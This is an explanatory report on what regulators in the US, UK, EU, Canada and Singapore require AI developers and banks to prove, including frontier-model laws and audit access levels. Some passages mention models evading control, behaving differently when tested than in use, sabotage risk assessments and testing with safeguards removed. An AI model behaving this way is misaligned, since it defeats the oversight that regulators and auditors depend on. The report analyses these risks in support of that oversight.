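| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls again; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The name of the responsible executive and the error figures that person receives |
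| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity again | A timed drill in which staff switch the agent off |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results, and internal auditors' checks on them |

The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This seems right, and it means the evidence a bank needs depends on what the system can do to customers and to the bank, not on how intelligent the supplier says its model is.

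The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for assigning systems to risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists the factors a bank could consider, including how serious the decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data is, what it has permission to do and which other systems depend on it. The OCC doesn't require banks to adopt the tiers, so two banks could put the same agent in different tiers and test it to different extents.

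The assurance pillar comes closest to specifying what counts as audit evidence. It is meant to provide evidence that controls over a system "continue to operate effectively", which a test before launch can't show alone. The pillar covers controls more than results. A bank could prove that a reviewer approved every refund over $50 and still not know how many of those refunds were correct.

Morrison Foerster reports that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the system is. A bank might test a drafting tool once with its own staff, and have a separate team test the refund agent every month. But the OCC leaves the bank to decide how many refunds that team should try, and an examiner who thinks 200 is too few can rely only on professional judgement. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance,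 which suggests that reporting only an average may not be enough.

Internal audit is listed alongside "independent challenge", which is recognisably the 2011 idea under a slightly different name. Although the bank pays its internal auditors, they normally report to its board, so they can criticise the managers who run the agent. They can also see transcripts and source code that an outsider might struggle to get.

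The component on model risk management brings back more of the 2011 approach. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some of its principles "may be instructive" for generative systems, but a bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to a system's randomness, its rate of change and its reliance on a supplier. A bank that disbanded its validation team in April because generative AI was out of scope would therefore probably have needed it again by November.

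The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### Guidance for examiners, no expectations for banks

The OCC says its framework for bank examiners creates no supervisory expectations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves. Almost everything in the framework is qualified by "may" or "could".

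Banks probably cannot safely ignore the framework, even though they are not required to follow it. Morrison Foerster notes that it gives them insight into what examiners may consider.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of congressional review, although the agencies had called it guidance. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that the guidance did not require small banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had been treating it as a requirement. American Banker's column *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, "on the basis of safety and soundness", and that the bank will need an answer, though it can choose what that answer is.

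The framework can be read in more than one way on whether banks should define a separate appetite for SI risk. The OCC says they need not, while according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component, the board and senior managers may establish one. These statements are compatible, but a cautious compliance officer will notice that a separate risk appetite is something an examiner could ask to see.

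A separate change in how examiners can criticise banks limits the framework's practical force. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies said these would replace a focus on "process and documentation concerns". The OCC also published its policy on Matters Requiring Attention, the formal notices it uses to tell a bank to fix something. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the revisions focus on problems that materially affect safety, soundness or compliance with the law. Under them, a large bank may face enforcement for practices that would not trigger it at a small one.

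An examiner can ask for the refund agent's test results but, if there are none, may struggle to turn that into a formal criticism. The framework contains no rules, so the bank hasn't broken any. The missing tests look like a documentation concern, and wrong refunds of $35 won't threaten a national bank.

The OCC still expects every activity to be safe, sound and lawful. Its older, enforceable safety-and-soundness standards call for internal audits that include adequate testing of information systems and adequate documentation of those tests. An examiner could therefore argue that an untested agent falls short of these standards, though they don't define "adequate", just as the AI Act doesn't define "appropriate".

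The agencies defended the August standards by arguing that examiners were spending their own time, and the banks', on paperwork that had little to do with whether a bank might fail. That complaint is fair for much of bank supervision but weaker for AI agents, because until something goes wrong, tests and documents are nearly all the evidence there is. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap the new limits. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks that AI makes possible.

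### What examiners ask in practice

The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that AI comes up in every bank examination, according to one of several unnamed sources. Examiners raise it in writing and orally. The sources said regulators were not yet prescriptive and mainly wanted to understand how banks use AI. The report predates the OCC's framework, so the questions have probably become more structured since.

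A bank needs different evidence to answer open questions like these than to complete a checklist. To answer "Where do you use generative AI?", it needs a complete inventory, which is hard to maintain when a supplier can add a chatbot to existing software in an update. To answer "How do you know it works?", it needs someone who can explain the tests and what they left out, not just a folder of certificates.

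State examiners have more concrete guidance. In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Most of those banks are small, and many could not write a testing programme from scratch, so a published list of documents may help them more than it would help a large bank with its own validation department. But the list only identifies documents an examiner might request, which doesn't establish whether their contents are good enough.

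### Britain applies the duties it already has

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has chosen not to write a separate rulebook for AI. A British bank's AI agent must follow the same rules that would apply to a clerk or a spreadsheet. Two of those rules matter most for evidence.

Under the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must also monitor their customers' outcomes, check whether some groups do worse than others, and report the findings to their board every year. The duty therefore legally requires firms to collect the fifth kind of audit evidence, outcomes in use.

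The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business. When a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can fine the manager in charge of that area, or take other action against them, if it shows that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who approved an AI agent will therefore want a record of what the tests showed at the time and which questions went unanswered.

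British banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. Its principles on model risk apply to banks approved to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles define a model's output as quantitative or qualitative, so a language model can count as a model in the UK, although the US agencies exclude it. A bank that operates in both countries may have to validate its chatbot for the PRA but only discuss it with the US agencies.

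The FCA has added explanation to these duties during 2026:

- The Mills Review, published in July, looked at the longer-term effects of AI on retail finance and set out five levels of autonomy.
- The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They come from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing, where firms try out systems with the regulator's support.
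- The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms that develop or deploy agents in financial services, and also for technology providers and social media platforms.

A scale of autonomy is useful because it requires a firm to specify how much control a customer has handed over, but the evidence needed also depends on the consequences. An agent that rounds up each purchase and saves the difference might act as independently as one that moves a customer's life savings, but the second needs more proof. The FDA's risk grid has a separate axis for consequences, and the OCC mentions consequences and "transfer of agency" together. Considering both seems better than relying on either one.

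Unlike principles, published examples let a firm compare its own file with one that the regulator has already judged. They help less when a firm's evidence falls between the examples. Using invented numbers, if the FCA praised a firm that tested an agent on 10,000 cases and faulted one that tested it on 50, a firm that used 1,000 would still have to guess whether that was enough. Firms may also use a praised method on a product it doesn't suit.

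The inclusion of technology providers and social media platforms is notable because the FCA's direct powers are strongest over the firms it authorises. The company that owns the model behind a bank's agent may hold the most important evidence without being authorised by the FCA. The bank will probably have to get that evidence by contract, as the Irish lender did.

The weakness of the British approach is that it depends on judgement after the event. A firm can test extensively and still learn from the FCA two years later that a harm was foreseeable. Fixed pass marks would remove that uncertainty, but a duty to achieve good outcomes is harder to game than a test and doesn't go out of date when a supplier releases a new model.

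### Canada and Singapore

Canada took the opposite approach to the US. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, give each one a risk rating, and match the depth of validation, approval and monitoring to that rating. Canadian banks know that OSFI expects them to try to do this even for a rented foundation model, though it will be hard.

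In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines for AI risk, including risk from generative AI and agents, at all financial institutions. An institution would rate how material each use is based on its possible impact, the complexity of the technology and how much the institution relies on it. The rating would guide controls over data, fairness, human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes.

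| | Generative AI | Consequence of not following the text |
|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (April 2026) | Excluded | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Main subject | None directly, since it is addressed to examiners |
| Canada's E-23 (from May 2027) | Included | OSFI can raise it in supervision |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines (2025) | Included | No legal penalty, but observance can affect MAS's view of an institution's risk |

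Singapore seems the most candid of the four about how binding its guidance is. MAS does not treat its guidelines in general as law, but it does consider them when assessing a firm. Banks everywhere treat supervisory guidance in roughly this way, whatever the guidance says about its own legal force.

Some convergence may come from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies and has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. In remarks reprinted in *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she wanted to finalise its report on these practices later in 2026 as an American contribution to the G20. Sound practices agreed at that level tend to be general, so they are unlikely to specify a number of tests.

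### An agent that moves savings

Suppose an American bank and a British one launch the same agent. It monitors a customer's current account (a checking account in the US) and moves spare money into whichever savings account pays the most interest, including accounts at other banks. The customer gives permission once, and the agent must always leave at least 1,000 dollars or pounds in the current account. The agent has 50,000 users at each bank and makes one transfer a month for each user, which comes to 600,000 transfers a year per bank.

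This system is risky by the OCC's factors. It acts without approval and can send money outside the bank. Some of its mistakes are also hard to undo, because a customer may not be able to withdraw from a one-year fixed deposit to pay the rent.

The bank should first take decisions away from the model. If ordinary payment software rejects any transfer that would leave less than $1,000, the bank can prove that the limit holds by testing that software, including with two simultaneous transfers. Without that block, the bank would need about 30,000 random tests without a failure to show that the agent breaches the limit less than once in 10,000 transfers. At 600,000 transfers a year, a rate of one in 10,000 would still allow 60 breaches.

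Software can't block a misunderstanding so easily. A customer might write "I'll need this for a house deposit in June", and the agent might lock the money up until December. Suppose the bank tests 3,000 such instructions and experts find that the agent misread six. The error rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%. If every customer gives one instruction a year, around 100 will have money in the wrong place, though the true figure could be from about 40 to 220.

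How quickly the bank can stop the agent matters under the OCC's resilience pillar, and accuracy tests don't measure it. The agent makes about 1,640 transfers on an average day, so a fault that staff take six hours to notice would affect about 410. But wages arrive together, and if half of a month's transfers happen on one payday, the same delay would affect about 6,250. The bank should run the shutdown drill at payday volumes, and an examiner could usefully ask whether it did.

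Suppose the American examiner finds that the bank never ran the 3,000-instruction test. If 100 customers lose $300 each, the total is $30,000, which is negligible for a bank with billions in capital. Under the August standards, the examiner may find it easier to criticise the bank for breaking a specific law than for not knowing how often its agent misreads people.

US federal rules on electronic transfers generally give a bank ten business days to investigate an error that a customer reports, or longer if it provisionally credits the money. If a customer denies authorising a transfer, both US and UK law put the burden of proof on the bank. So the firmest evidence requirement in both countries comes from laws written long before generative AI. To meet it, the bank needs a record of the exact permission each customer gave and a way to trace every transfer to that permission.

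The British approach requires more than proof that a customer authorised a transfer, because an authorised transfer can still be bad for her. Suppose 45,000 customers with regular wages each gain £90 a year in interest. The other 5,000 have irregular incomes, and the agent keeps moving their money just before a bill arrives, so each loses £30 after overdraft charges. The average gain across all customers is £78, which hides these losses. Every transfer was within the customer's permission and left £1,000 in the account. The FCA could still ask why the bank sold the agent to people it predictably made worse off, and the bank would need results broken down by income pattern to answer.

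The evidence each supervisor would probably care about most looks like this:

| Evidence | OCC examiner | FCA supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on what the agent can do | Central, under the purpose pillar | Shows whom the bank designed the product for |
| Six misread instructions in 3,000 | Whether the testing matched the possible consequences | What the bank did about a harm it could now foresee |
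| Losses among people with irregular incomes | Relevant mainly if the bank broke a law or the sums are large | Central, under the Consumer Duty |
| Payday shutdown drill | Central, under the resilience pillar | Relevant to preventing foreseeable harm |
| Approval of the launch | An accountable executive | A senior manager who may be personally liable |

None of the five items is expensive for a bank, and a sensible bank would produce them all in either country. The British bank has more reason to look for the 5,000 unhappy customers before they complain.

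The agent may also belong to the customer. A customer could instruct a technology company's general assistant to log in and move her savings. The bank would then have no test results for the assistant, no control over its instructions and perhaps no way to distinguish it from the customer. The OCC's resilience component mentions outside agents that interact through a bank's channels, and the FCA's November page addresses the technology providers. The bank can still produce evidence about its own systems, such as transfer limits, a delay before large payments to new accounts, and a record of how the request arrived. It can't show that the assistant interpreted her instructions correctly, and its supervisor currently has no obvious way to make the assistant's developer show this either.

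## What must developers of the most capable models show?

Developers of the most capable models must give regulators, and usually the public, their own account of how they look for catastrophic risks and what they found. As of December 2026, no law in force in Europe or the United States requires an independent audit of that account or specifies how low the risk must be. Europe's rules go further than the American ones because the European Commission can now test a model itself.

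### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the high-risk products built on them, such as the Irish lender's credit assistant.

Article 53 applies to nearly all general-purpose models. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give the authorities this documentation on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models don't have to document the model or inform these companies unless the model poses a systemic risk.

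Systemic risk means risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes it when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For these models, Article 55 adds four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it, and document the results.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
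- Protect the model and its hardware with "adequate" cybersecurity.

The article contains no figures, so a developer could say it had evaluated a model whether it tested the model for a weekend or for three months.

### The framework and the model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that doesn't sign must show in some other adequate way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

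The safety chapter always covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must write two main documents about these risks.

The first is a framework for the whole company. It sorts models into risk tiers by measurable abilities, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when the company will reach the next tier. At least one tier must be beyond any model the company has built. For cyberattacks, a developer might start a new tier when a model can break into half of a set of practice networks without help. Another developer could set the threshold at 80%, but each has to choose before it knows how its next model will score.

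The second document is a report on each model, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The developer must argue in it that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. Stating those conditions may be the most useful requirement in the Code, because the AI Office then knows what to watch for after release.

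The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to see what a test looked like, but they may not reveal marking errors. If the developer marked 10% of the answers wrongly, five samples have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those answers.

### When a developer may skip external evaluation

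The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model as well as the developer's own staff, with two exceptions.

A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on quick capability tests and have no known design feature that increases the risk. This exemption is sensible for minor updates, though quick tests may miss a new ability that nobody thought to test for.

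The other exception applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception looks easier to abuse, because the developer judges who is qualified and decides what to offer them. If it offers an evaluator two weeks of restricted access and the evaluator declines, that refusal would help the developer qualify for the exception.

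Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people think the Act and the Code imply a need for independent auditors. The Code's evaluators only test what a model can do, while an auditor would also check whether the developer followed its own framework.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can require documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or by other means, including access to the source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict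 or withdraw the model.

Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has formally used these powers yet. The Office could ask for documents without announcing the request, and a provider that signed the Code already has to send it the framework and model reports. The powers probably matter most as a threat, because a developer that knows officials might rerun its tests has more reason to report the results honestly.

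### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The state's governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert.

Both laws apply to "frontier" models, trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. A compute threshold is easy to check but crude, because a developer with better training methods could build an equally capable model with less compute.

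Both laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Neither law would cover a model that gives millions of people wrong answers about their bank fees.

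Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a third state law that Governor Pritzker signed in July. The three compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
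| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

California and New York require identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The report on each model must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

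A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, or for a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the published documents some weight as evidence, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. For example, a promise to test each model for cyber risk is much harder to break than a promise to test each model on 100 practice networks.

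Developers can redact trade secrets and security details. In New York, they must describe and justify each type of redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later read what was redacted.

The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Internal use matters because developers increasingly use AI to do their own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work, completing most of a task from a high-level request. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model until outsiders get access to it. For internal use, New York requires developers to give the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally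 every three months, and California has a similar rule. The state does not receive the test results behind the summary.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says California chose transparency and disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good argument against writing a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against having someone check the disclosures, since the checker could use whatever tests are current.

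From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and to explain any deviation. Levi and colleagues summarise the audit as covering compliance and the internal controls behind it. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and get a clean report on a dangerous model. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but AI safety auditors mostly don't.

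### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts could override those laws.

Congress has considered overriding state laws at least twice this year. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a House draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that none of the three states has. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December, so California's law remains in force and New York's is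 due to start in four weeks.

A federal law might require more evidence than the states do. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, one federal proposal, the GAAIA, would require assessment by an independent third party. The Center also thinks the three states could set a national standard without Congress, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills.

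### What each kind of access can prove

Most of these laws leave open how deeply an outsider gets to look, which largely determines what an audit can prove.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a company's computer network without expert help. An auditor builds 100 practice networks and gets these (invented) results:

| Access | What the auditor does | Networks breached | What this shows |
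|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the public version | Asks the model to break in | 2 | What an ordinary user could do today |
| Outputs with safeguards off | Repeats the test without filters, on a version that doesn't refuse | 15 | What someone who got past the safeguards could do |
| Model internals | Trains the model further on hacking tasks, then repeats the test | 40 | Closer to the most a skilled thief could get from a stolen copy |
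| Company records | Reads the developer's own test logs | 55 | That the developer's staff, with better tools, had already done more |

With only the first kind of access, the auditor would report a success rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%. The interval would be calculated correctly, but it would cover only sampling error and not the much larger error, in this case, from the auditor not knowing how to get the model to perform at its best.

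A model's outputs are still the best evidence of what the public will encounter, and an auditor can collect them without relying on anyone's documentation. They can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are poor evidence that it lacks one.

Access to internals can mean seeing the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, reading the activity inside the network, or changing the model through further training. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that auditors could build statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the one they tested is the one on sale. Without such a check, a developer could give the auditor a safer version, or the wrong one by mistake.

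A model may also behave differently during testing than in use, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they would be for ordinary software.

An auditor can learn things from company records that no amount of testing can reveal, such as whether managers ignored a warning before release. Suppose a developer ran 40 evaluations and misreported four. An auditor who reruns ten of them, chosen at random, has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four, but may have no chance if the developer chooses the ten.

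Records can also reveal models that the developer never mentioned. If a company ran 50,000 chips for 200 days, and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the total is

50,000 × 200 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶

If the training logs account for only 2 × 10²⁶ of these calculations, the rest would be enough to train another model that counts as frontier under the state laws. The company may have an ordinary explanation, such as using the chips to serve customers or counting idle chips as busy, but the auditor can now ask about the gap.

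*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should examine the whole company as well as its models. For example, a developer can protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) carelessly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters an auditor approved for the public service.

### Four assurance levels

The same paper, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, groups these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which have no legal force. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

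| Level | Time | Main access | What a good result would mean | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Practice matches policy in the areas the auditor sampled | $1 million or more |
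| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models in full, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The auditor has probably found any serious gap or major hidden training run | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

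Trust changes most between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the first two levels, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assumes that the company isn't lying. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 draws on ideas from arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

The paper recommends at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and that the most advanced companies move up to AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, the last two only with significant investment.

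The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million audit is 0.2% of that. Finding enough qualified auditors and persuading companies to give them access both look harder than paying for an audit.

Audits at every level also go out of date. The paper recommends that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop a level when one of them changes. This approach is a large improvement on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which stays valid even if the company replaces its model. It fits less well with an annual audit like the one in Illinois, since a developer may release several models between audits.

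### AEF-1 and the first graded audit

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1. Evaluators use the standard's checklist to show that an evaluation met minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally has access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results.

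An evaluator using the practice networks could therefore meet the minimum with only the first row of access and report that the model breached two of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. AEF-1 is a useful standard for fair testing conditions. It tells a reader that the evaluator could choose the tests and report the results, but little about how the company is run.

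Adan and colleagues also ask whether an evaluator could repeat its work without anyone's permission. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing for one of these tests, but there is no record of it running a model. Across the cases, evaluators that designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partially independent. An evaluator that relies on free credits from a developer can lose them after an unwelcome report, so one fair evaluation doesn't guarantee that the next will be fair.

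*Frontier AI Auditing* counts a completed review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, at which the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which assessed the risk that Anthropic's own model might undermine the company's work. METR staff are among the paper's many co-authors, so the grade would carry more weight if it came from people with no connection to the review. It is unclear whether any audit has reached AAL-2 since.

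### Security and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their models. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and each additional person with access gives thieves another way to reach the weights. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Some information is also legally restricted. Export controls, for example, may prevent foreign nationals on the audit team from seeing it.

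The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are leading developers, is cautious about third-party assessments, saying they can help confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". If each developer decides what is appropriate, the model that most needs an audit might not get one.

Most of the proposed answers copy the ways businesses already show secrets to outsiders. Companies considering a merger let a small "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated environment, and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could work at the developer's offices on a monitored computer, without taking copies. Different auditors could each see one part of the company. The public would get a redacted report, and the board, or in some cases a regulator, would get the full version.

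A newer idea is to run the tests inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, so that the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions and can't train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that weren't in production. The method also helps only with tests, so an auditor who needs to know why a manager approved a release still has to read the emails or talk to the manager.

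These safeguards can give the developer too much control over the auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a written agreement that covers access, the handling of information, the evaluator's independence and legal protection for honest work. The agreement could include rules for storing, reviewing and deleting the evaluator's notes. But the paper warns that excessive developer control over access, notes or records may cost the assessment its independence or credibility. For example, a developer allowed to delete notes for security reasons could use that permission to remove a finding. Leaving a sealed copy of the notes with a third party would protect confidential information without letting the developer erase findings.

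An auditor's needs are also hard to predict. An auditor testing a model's hacking ability may find a gap in the logs and then want records of how the company used its chips. Granting such requests too quickly could expose sensitive systems, while slow approval could use up most of a three-week audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests rapid independent mediation for these disputes, and an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already do something similar. When a client withholds its books, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors can take that into account.

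## When does a human reviewer change what must be proved?

Developers of frontier models must produce evidence because of how much computing power they used in training, regardless of how the model is later used. But many laws on decisions about individual people apply only if a system makes the decision or weighs heavily in it. A company can therefore sometimes avoid having to produce evidence by having an employee approve each output, in which case nobody has to measure the system's errors, even though it still makes the same ones.

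How much the employee has to do varies a great deal from one rule to the next.

| Rule | What triggers it | What takes a system out | Duties that then fall away |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A significant decision "based solely on automated processing" | A person with real authority makes the decision | Human intervention, a right to contest, an explanation of the logic |
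| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A use listed in Annex III | The system does a minor or preparatory task and doesn't profile anyone | Nearly the whole evidence file |
| US exclusion for clinical decision support | Software with a medical purpose | A clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations | Evidence for the FDA before sale |
| California's privacy rules | Technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making | A person who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Notice, opt-out, explanation, a risk assessment for that use |
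| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" discretion | The output counts no more than some other criterion and overrules nothing | Annual bias audit, publication, notice |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Output that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision | The output has only a trivial effect | Notice, explanation, records, human review |

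### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

GDPR Article 22 restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a single human click doesn't end that restriction. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a company can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The authorities also want the company's impact assessment to record how much a person is involved and at what stage.

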